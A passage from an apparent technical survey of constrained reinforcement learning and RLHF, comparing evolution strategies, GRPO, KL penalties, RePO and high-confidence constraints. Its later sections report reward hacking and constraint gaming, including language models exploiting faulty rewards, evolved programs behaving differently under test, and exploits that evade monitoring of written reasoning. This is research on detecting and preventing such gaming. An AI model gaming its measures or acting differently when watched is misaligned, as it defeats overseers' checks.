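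*CSPO* also counts how many of the last 350 epochs (70% of training) were over the limit. On Ant, the count was about 123 for CSPO and 122 for PPO-Lagrangian. On Hopper, it was 13 for CSPO and 83 for PPO-Lagrangian. Once over the limit, CSPO recovered faster than both PPO-Lagrangian and PID control on all nine tasks. PID control had shorter violations than PPO-Lagrangian on seven tasks but spent more epochs over the limit on seven, so it seems to have replaced long violations with frequent short ones.

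### Rankings that changed with the settings

The *CSPO* results also reverse an earlier ranking. When Yang and colleagues introduced PCPO, which projects after each reward step, it earned about 15% more reward than the best earlier methods. In the *CSPO* experiments, it earned less than CPO on Ant (1,729 against 3,056), Humanoid (4,706 against 6,213), Hopper and PointGoal. One likely reason is that these experiments used a trust region size of 0.01, whereas Yang and colleagues used 0.0001, which favoured PCPO.

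CPO met the cost limit in six of the seven industrial cases where at least one method did, but exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks, with costs of 26.9, 27.4 and 33.3. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS had the highest return of the methods that met the limit, but it exceeded the limit on CarGoal and PointGoal, with a cost of about 31 on each.

The finding that multipliers work poorly with stored experience has held up better. It appears in the industrial problems and in the racing results of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, although that group's controller did help TD3 on another task.

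### A reward for short answers

The driving and poisoned-data experiments described earlier compared optimizers for language models under explicit limits. Comparisons of evolution strategies (ES) with GRPO have set no such limits, but they measure side effects that a developer might want to limit.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES to train all the parameters of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each iteration uses 30 perturbed copies of the model. They standardized the copies' scores, as GRPO does with the scores of answers, instead of ranking them, so a very bad copy affects the update more than a slightly bad one.

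In one experiment, they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model only for short answers. For the prompt "Name one primary color", the target was "Red", and the reward depended on how closely the answer's length matched the target's. Nothing checked whether the answer was correct, so three random symbols would score as well as "Red". Qiu and colleagues ran each setting four times and measured the KL divergence from the original model on held-out prompts:

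| Method | KL penalty weight | Reward | KL from original model | Nonsense answers seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, smaller noise | None | 0.889 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, larger noise | None | 0.919 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

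ES never produced the short nonsense, even without a penalty to discourage it. Its rewards also varied much less between runs, with standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.008 compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO.

The KL figures are harder to interpret because the averages leave out the models that gave nonsense answers, so the 0.861 for unpenalized GRPO covers only the runs that went well. That figure is also close to the 0.813 for ES with larger noise, so only ES with smaller noise clearly drifted less. Oddly, GRPO drifted further with a penalty than without one. The excluded models might explain this, or it might be chance, since there were four runs and the standard deviations were large.

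Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES avoids the nonsense because it improves the average score of a neighbourhood of models. An exploit that works for only one model in the neighbourhood adds little to that average. They also point out that GRPO samples each word at random, which gives it more chances to find an exploit, while their ES always takes each model's most probable words. They present this as a hypothesis, and averaging would not protect against an exploit that works across the whole neighbourhood.

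### How a KL penalty discourages nonsense

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) describes the KL penalty as the most common protection against it.

Under a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal model weights each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β). Suppose the original model is a million times as likely to answer "Red" as a certain nonsense string. If both answers receive the same reward, the ideal model keeps the ratio at a million to one for any positive β. If the nonsense receives 0.1 more, the ratio falls to about 116,000 to one at β = 0.0464, but to only 45 to one at β = 0.01. A weak penalty can therefore fail when an exploit has a small advantage in reward.

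A strong penalty also slows useful learning. In *GARDO* (2025), image generators trained with GRPO and no KL penalty scored well on the training reward but poorly on other measures of image quality and diversity. A standard penalty slowed training, so the paper proposes one that applies selectively and adapts as training proceeds. With it, the models learned as fast as without a penalty and did better on the other measures.

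In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the main directions of the parameter updates changed much more in runs where the model hacked the reward than in clean runs. Projecting the gradients onto directions taken from a clean run delayed the hacking and preserved more of the models' mathematical performance.

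### Forgetting after ES training

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion about ES. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 examples of Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage. HellaSwag accuracy fell to about 10% below its peak with ES but stayed stable with GRPO. After 500 iterations, ES had moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO.

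The two studies differ in task, model size and what they measured. Qiu and colleagues measured KL on prompts like those they had trained on, while Abdi and colleagues tested an unrelated ability. Their results don't contradict each other, because a model can change little on the trained task and a lot elsewhere. With ES, HellaSwag accuracy fell as KL rose, but with GRPO it stayed stable over a wider range of KL. The same KL limit might therefore protect old abilities under one optimizer but not the other.

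The two studies do disagree about how well GRPO learns Countdown:

| Model | Study | ES accuracy | GRPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 13.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

Qiu and colleagues tuned GRPO separately for each model and used a single setting for ES, yet Abdi and colleagues got far better results from GRPO with a different implementation. This weakens the case that ES learns the task better, and tuning evidently can't make up for other differences in how researchers set up a baseline.

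### Two kinds of drift in one experiment

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tested both claims on one 4-billion-parameter model, which they trained on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension in turn. They turned off GRPO's KL penalty, so neither method had explicit protection against drift.

After training on Countdown, ES had drifted less than GRPO on that task, with a KL of 0.21 compared with 0.38, in line with Qiu and colleagues. But ES drifted more on other tasks. For example, training on mathematics changed the model's chemistry answers by a KL of 0.62 with ES and 0.01 with GRPO. Averaged over three seeds, drift on other tasks was 53% as large as drift on the trained task for ES and 23% as large for GRPO. The ES figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points.

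General knowledge, measured by the MMLU test, fell by 3.7 points with ES and rose by 0.8 with GRPO. Instruction following rose by 2.2 points with ES and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. With 300 ES iterations per task, the model learned each task better in isolation but lost much of what it had learned earlier in the sequence, whereas it stayed fairly stable with 100.

Hoy and colleagues explain the large parameter changes as a random walk. Most directions in parameter space barely affect the reward, so ES receives almost no useful signal about them, but it still moves along them at random. Their theory predicts a total distance of about

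α√(dT/N),

where α is the learning rate, d the number of parameters, T the number of iterations and N the number of copies. With their settings (α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion and N = 30), the formula gives:

| Iterations | Predicted distance | ES distance | GRPO distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

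The match is so close because standardized scores fix the size of each step. If the copies' scores were pure noise, the model would move just as far. This may also explain why Abdi and colleagues saw HellaSwag accuracy keep falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off at about 200 iterations. Once there is little left to learn, standardization magnifies the small differences that remain between the copies' scores, and the model keeps moving. According to the formula, using four times as many copies would halve the distance.

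### A reply on forgetting

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that moving far means forgetting. In their experiments on four models, ES moved 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO with a similar amount of computation. They trained three of the models on grade-school mathematics and tested them on five other tasks. These are the average changes from the original models, in percentage points, when a model gets one attempt at each question and when it gets 32 and needs only one correct answer:

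| Model | ES, one attempt | GRPO, one attempt | ES, 32 attempts | GRPO, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.5 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Neither method caused broad forgetting. Ba and colleagues say that ES preserved other abilities better than GRPO, but this is true only when the model gets many attempts. With one attempt, which is how most people use a model, GRPO did better on all three.

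Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on a small training set. That fits the results of Abdi and colleagues and of Hoy and colleagues, who used 200 examples per task. But Ba and colleagues also changed the training task and the tests, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training set size.

They also undid the smallest parameter changes after training. Performance on the trained task held up until they had removed a very large share of them, which supports the idea that most of the movement is noise. But noise that doesn't affect the trained task could still damage other abilities.

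Forgetting also occurs outside language models. Carta (2026), in *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks*, trained simulated robots on a sequence of movement tasks with plain evolution strategies and found severe forgetting. Replaying earlier tasks during training greatly reduced the forgetting, but more replay made new tasks harder to learn.

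## Constraint gaming

Constraint gaming means satisfying a constraint as measured while defeating its purpose. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an early case from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving new versions of them. Researchers had capped each version's processor time to prevent runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. They met the limit because sleeping doesn't count as processor time, but they never did their task.

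Gaming usually produces the same false pass on a fresh test of the same kind because, unlike elite-selection bias, it doesn't depend on luck. It can happen in three ways. A limit on an average lets good results in some cases offset bad ones in others. A faulty measure counts some violations as compliance. And a system that can act on its surroundings may change the measure's inputs.

### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

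Safe RLHF and its successors score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it, then limit the average score. Suppose the limit is 0 and a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are safe and score −10 each, and 40 are unsafe and score 5 each. The average is −4, which is within the limit. With these scores, the model could give 66 unsafe answers out of 100 and still meet the limit.

Training can favour this outcome. With a Lagrange multiplier, reducing cost by one unit counts the same on any answer. Suppose adding a disclaimer to a harmless answer lowers its cost from −5 to −10 and loses 1 point of reward, while refusing a dangerous request lowers the cost from 5 to 0 and loses 3 points. Both changes reduce cost by 5 units, but the disclaimer loses less reward, so the optimizer lowers the average cost with disclaimers first and leaves the dangerous answer unchanged.

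Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their most direct test, they started with a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make the model safer, but training under a constraint on every answer reduced the number of unsafe answers.

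Their method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(0, C) before averaging. The 100 answers above then have an average cost of 2 instead of −4, and the average is 0 only if the model gives no unsafe answers. Pandit and colleagues' penalty also ignored costs below the limit, but they averaged first, so a model with an average of −4 would have received no penalty.

In each batch, RePO trains on the safe answers for helpfulness alone and on the unsafe ones for a combination of reward and cost. The weight on cost rises with the average of max(0, C), up to a cap, and never falls. Peng and colleagues don't treat this weight as an ordinary Lagrange multiplier because the usual duality theory requires a policy that strictly satisfies the constraint, which is impossible when the lowest possible cost is zero.

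They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which uses DPO to train for helpfulness and safety in turn:

| Starting model | Method | Average cost (limit 0) | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
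| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is a clear case of compensation, since its average cost was far inside the limit while 23% of its answers were unsafe. How much RePO's per-answer rule contributed is less clear. On Llama, RePO also reached a much lower average cost, so part of its advantage may be general caution. On Alpaca, the average costs are close and RePO still had fewer than half as many unsafe answers, but other groups had trained and released the two baseline models.

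The last two columns use different test prompts, so the drop from 96% to 72% doesn't measure the cost model's error. Both judges rated RePO's answers the safest. RePO's helpfulness score, from the Safe RLHF reward model, was slightly higher than each starting model's. Although the constraint allows no unsafe answers, the cost model flagged about 4% of RePO's answers on Alpaca and 9% on Llama.

### What stricter limits still allow

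Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address uncertainty about the average. They set some prompts aside and train on the rest under a tightened constraint, in which the measured average plus a multiple of the standard deviation must stay within the limit. They then test the finished model on the unused prompts and calculate

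upper bound = average cost + t · s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m the number of test answers and t a constant that depends on the required confidence (about 1.65 for 95% confidence and a large sample). If the bound is above the limit, the procedure returns no model. The probability of returning a model whose true average exceeds the limit is then at most 5%, provided that the sample is large enough for the formula to be accurate.

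That guarantee covers the average score from a learned cost model. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the safety labels that gave the limit in Safe RLHF a fixed meaning. A limit of zero therefore does not necessarily separate safe answers from unsafe ones, even when the test shows with high confidence that the average score is below zero.

Entesari and Fazlyab justify their chance constraint, which limits how many examples fail, by proving that a limit of μ on average worsening allows any share of examples below μ/τ to worsen by more than a threshold τ. With an average limit of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.1, almost 20% of safety examples could worsen by more than the threshold. The share can't exceed 20%, but only because the proof doesn't allow improvements on some examples to offset deterioration on others. If improvements do count, as in Safe RLHF,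 a limit on the average doesn't cap the share in this way.

Three hypothetical models show how the rules differ. Model A gives the 100 answers described earlier, 60 with a cost of −10 and 40 with a cost of 5. Model B gives 97 answers with a cost of −1 and 3 with a cost of 30. All of Model C's answers have a cost of −0.1. The high-confidence test uses 400 new answers in the same proportions.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
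|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Average at most 0 with 95% confidence | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| At most 5% of answers above 0 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| No answer above 0 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Model A easily passes the high-confidence test, with an upper bound of −3.4, because the test checks only the average cost, which can be low despite 40 unsafe answers. Model B fails only because its rare, extreme costs make the average hard to estimate precisely. With 20,000 test answers, Model B would pass too, even though three in every hundred of its answers would still be just as dangerous.

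The chance constraint rejects Model A but doesn't measure how bad Model B's failures are. It also doesn't limit which cases may fail. If requests about one kind of weapon make up 3% of the prompts and refusing them loses the most reward, an optimizer could use the whole failure allowance on those requests.

Entesari and Fazlyab mention a variant that does respond to severity. It replaces the yes-or-no count of failures with exp(β(z − τ)), where z is how much an example worsens, so each extra unit of damage uses up much more of the allowance than the last. Suppose there are 5,000 safety examples, a tolerated share of 5% and a threshold τ of 0.1. With β = 50, a single example can worsen by at most about 0.21 if all the others stay the same. Under the ramp used in their experiments, it could worsen by 25.

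### Errors in the cost measure

Model C passes all four rules by a small margin. If the scorer underestimates every cost by 0.2, all 100 of the model's answers are unsafe, and none of the rules would reveal it.

Small scoring errors, like measurement noise, matter most at the constraint boundary, where a tiny error turns a violation into a pass. An optimizer tends to end up there when the reward increases with the cost. In the toy problem, a measure that reads 0.02 too low moves the apparent solution from sin x = 0.50 to 0.52. RePO's rule doesn't prevent this, because its penalty disappears as soon as the scorer gives an answer a cost of zero. However, its average costs of −12 to −14 suggest that most of its answers ended up far from the boundary.

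Larger errors in distant regions are dangerous if the optimizer can reach them. Suppose the measure works everywhere except between x = 1.40 and x = 1.45, where it reads 0.45 although sin x is about 0.99. The objective there is as low as 0.12, compared with 0.866 at the true solution. The barrier filter, starting at x = 0.4, would approach π/6 and never reach the faulty region. A population search that samples the whole interval and ranks feasible candidates first would rank points in the faulty region highest. It does worse than the barrier filter here because it is better at global search and so finds the false optimum.

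Lehman and colleagues report that when GenProg was used to repair a sorting program, the repaired program always returned an empty list. It passed the test because the test checked only whether the output was in order, and an empty list has nothing out of order.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied the same problem with rewards in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and trained a second model, the proxy, on its labels. Past a certain point, pushing the proxy's score higher made the gold-standard score fall, an effect called overoptimization.

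Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tried to prevent overoptimization with constraints. They trained GPT-2, a small model that was old by then, to write the next line of a conversation. One proxy reward measured similarity to a reference reply, and another measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic metrics as a stand-in for true quality.

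When they trained on either proxy alone, quality rose and then fell while the proxy kept increasing. They call the value at the turning point the proxy point. They then made the proxy points constraints and tried several versions:

- The best version stayed as close as possible to the original model while requiring both proxies to equal their proxy points. Its multipliers could become negative, so that training lowered a proxy that had overshot.
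- A version that required the proxies only to reach those points did almost as well. Its intent score kept rising past the proxy point, which may explain the small difference.
- A version that maximized both rewards subject to upper caps kept them below the caps but did worse, probably because training was less stable.

The first two also beat PPO with fixed weights. Moskovitz and colleagues had tuned those weights over ten runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. The best version was more stable than PPO when they trained for three times as long. Raising or lowering its thresholds by 10% made the results worse. If the thresholds were too low, quality levelled off early, and if they were too high, training pushed the proxies past the point where the proxies were useful.

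The method works only if the caps are set correctly, and setting them requires some access to true quality. Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the thresholds within a single training run, which saved computation but still required regular checks against the quality metric. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the method as a baseline with a learned reward model, and also located the proxy point by comparison with a gold-standard model.

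The proxy points may also depend on how the model was trained. The best combination of the two proxies differed from the points found for each one separately, so replies with the same intent score could be better or worse depending on what else had changed. Another optimizer might reach both scores through different replies, and the old caps would then be unreliable.

### Changing what the measure sees

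A perfectly accurate sensor can still mislead if the system controls what is in front of it. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026), a simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 squares. Four are dirty, one contains a bin, and the other 20 are clean. The robot can vacuum up one piece of dirt at a time and take it to the bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. The sensor counts squares that don't look dirty, so its reading starts at 20 and can reach 24 by either method.

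Osei trained the robot on the sensor's reading alone. It finished with a reading of 23, two pieces of dirt under rugs and none in the bin. (The published figures don't quite add up. A reading of 23 means that three squares had stopped looking dirty, but the accounts list only two.)

Osei then added a cost of 1 each time the robot covered dirt and a cost of 1 if it was still carrying dirt at the end of the episode. The paper calls this constrained reinforcement learning, but it is a fixed penalty with a weight of 2 and no stated limit. The robot also learned from 20 demonstrations of proper cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. Random exploration rarely finds the long chain of correct actions needed to deliver dirt, but covering dirt takes only one action. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's performance fell back towards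 the original level.

With both changes, the robot stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four pieces. It picked up a third but never delivered it, for a cost of 1. The sensor again read 23. Osei concludes that the cost term eliminated the gaming, but the paper lists undelivered dirt as a way to game the sensor, and the robot still left dirt undelivered.

The weight may not have been enough to discourage it. Picking up dirt raises the reading by 1 immediately, but the penalty of 2 comes only at the end of the 40-step episode. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95, so if the robot picks up the dirt at least 14 steps before the end, the discounted penalty is less than 1. Ignoring the shaping reward, the robot then gets a higher return by carrying the dirt until time runs out than by leaving it on the floor.

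The paper proves that, in every episode,

increase in the sensor reading = pieces delivered + total cost.

Each piece of dirt that disappears from view must be in the bin, under a rug or held by the robot, and the cost counts the last two. If a hard limit capped the total cost at K, the robot would have to put at least the increase in the reading minus K into the bin. Osei didn't train a version with a hard limit.

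The equation also shows that the cost term reveals the true objective, because subtracting the cost from the sensor's increase leaves the number of pieces delivered. To write this cost, a developer must already know every way to fool the sensor and be able to observe each one. The experiment shows that penalizing known exploits can help on one layout, in an environment that has no other exploits.

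Evolved programs have defeated tests in a subtler way. Lehman and colleagues report that Charles Ofria, a researcher studying digital organisms (programs that copy themselves and mutate), wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. He measured each mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and removed any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level at first, then rose anyway.

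The test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly outside it. Ofria changed the test to use random inputs, as the normal environment did. This helped, but other organisms then performed the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time, and one that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing.

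The organisms did not need to plan this. The test removed mutants that replicated quickly during it and kept those that replicated quickly only outside it, so it selected for organisms that behaved differently in the two environments. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment, where they mattered, and removing any organism about to replicate faster than its ancestors.

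Programs can also damage the test. In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched files containing the right answers. One program deleted the files, and it and all its peers then received perfect scores. When candidates share a test setup, one of them can make the ranking meaningless.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases from more recent AI research, most of them recounted by the scientists involved. It concludes that large models trained on internet data haven't solved these problems and can make them worse. The editors of both collections chose anecdotes that were interesting, so the collections can't show how often gaming happens or which optimizers are most prone to it.

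### Where the optimizer makes a difference

Of the forms of constraint gaming, offsetting unsafe answers with safe ones depends least on the optimizer. A limit on the average permits it, so any method that finds the best policy under that limit will offset answers this way if that improves the objective. A method that stops well inside the limit may do so less, but changing the constraint is the more reliable remedy.

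When a measure is faulty, the choice of optimizer affects which errors training reaches. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of using a score: changing a model's weights, selecting among its sampled outputs, and rewriting its prompt. The paper relies on short proofs, a calculated example and published studies, and reports no new experiments with language models.

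In the calculated example, a model can give five outputs, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%. Their true qualities are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. One faulty score overrates the two rarest outputs, and another overrates the commonest, which is worthless. A formula that can shift probability freely between outputs stands in for weight training. A formula that can shift it only in one fixed direction, by a limited amount, stands in for prompting. The average true quality works out as follows:

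| Method | Rare outputs overrated, highest quality reached | Rare outputs overrated, final quality | Common output overrated, final quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Weight training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best of up to 4,096 samples | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompting | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The limited method is the safest when the score overrates rare outputs, because it can't concentrate on them. But if the score overrates a common output, every method does badly, and the limit on prompting offers little protection. So no ranking of the three methods holds for every faulty score. Wahi chose the formulas for illustration, so they don't establish how real training or real prompts behave.

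One of the proofs limits how much more a score can overstate quality after optimization than before:

extra overstatement ≤ M√(KL/2),

where M is the width of the range of possible scoring errors and KL is the divergence from the original model. The bound holds for all three methods, but it is loose. If quality and score both lie between 0 and 1, M can be as large as 2. Choosing the better-scored of just two samples has a divergence of up to 0.19, and the bound then allows an extra overstatement of 0.62.

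Wahi also matches defences across the methods and separates established mechanisms from analogies. A limit on prompt edits resembles a KL penalty because both restrict change. But only the KL penalty controls how far behaviour moves, since a one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour more than a page of extra text. The bound therefore doesn't apply to an edit limit.

There is less evidence from real-world systems. In an earlier production system that Wahi describes, one prompt change that adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. This shows that prompt optimization can exploit a judge, but there was no controlled comparison with other optimizers.

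*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compares optimizers by testing whether models could rediscover loopholes in social regulations that authorities had since closed, without being told to exploit them. Reinforcement learning recovered 61.25% of the loopholes with a precision of 90.85%, and outperformed search methods that don't train the model when given the same number of attempts. So the optimizer can affect how many loopholes a system finds, at least in this setting.

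Whether a system can alter a measurement depends first on the actions available to it. A robot can't hide dirt under rugs if there are none, whichever method trains it. If the action is available, the optimizer affects how easily training finds it, and Osei's robot could find it by chance.

### Exploits written into prompts

The optimizer also affects whether anyone can see what a system has learned. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, compared reinforcement learning with GEPA, the prompt optimizer from the selection-bias experiments. They used a model with 30 billion parameters and three tasks with faulty rewards:

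- Half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint at a wrong answer, and the reward went to the hinted answer.
- Users asked whether a delusional idea was true. For users who trusted AI, the reward went to agreement.
- The model had to link words through common phrases and list possible flaws in its own answer. A grader read the whole response, so leaving out the flaws could earn a better grade.

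The word task is another case of changing what the measure detects, while in the other two tasks the reward itself is wrong. None of the tasks includes a separate constraint, so they show how exploits become visible but not how often models would break a constraint.

Among models that often exploited the reward, the GEPA prompts stated the strategy more consistently than the written reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning. The prompts usually described it in detail, while the reasoning tended to mention it only in passing. When Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the instructions that encouraged the exploit, exploitation fell and true performance rose without retraining. However, they had told that model which exploit to look for, which a developer couldn't do if the exploit were unknown.

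Most of the GEPA runs also included instructions to look for exploits, because the models that wrote the prompts seemed to avoid suggesting them. Another test suggested that the prompts were still easier to monitor even without those instructions. GEPA generally earned less reward than reinforcement learning, and in two of the three tasks no prompt fully matched it. Some exploits that reinforcement learning finds may therefore never appear in a prompt.

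The exploits were all simple enough for a model to carry out without written reasoning, and monitoring that reasoning works least well on such exploits. For complicated exploits, such as those in programming tasks, Biddulph and Carroll expect prompts to be about as revealing as written reasoning, but not necessarily more. A prompt also may not mention bad behaviour that the model already shows without it. In rare cases, a prompt caused exploitation without describing it.
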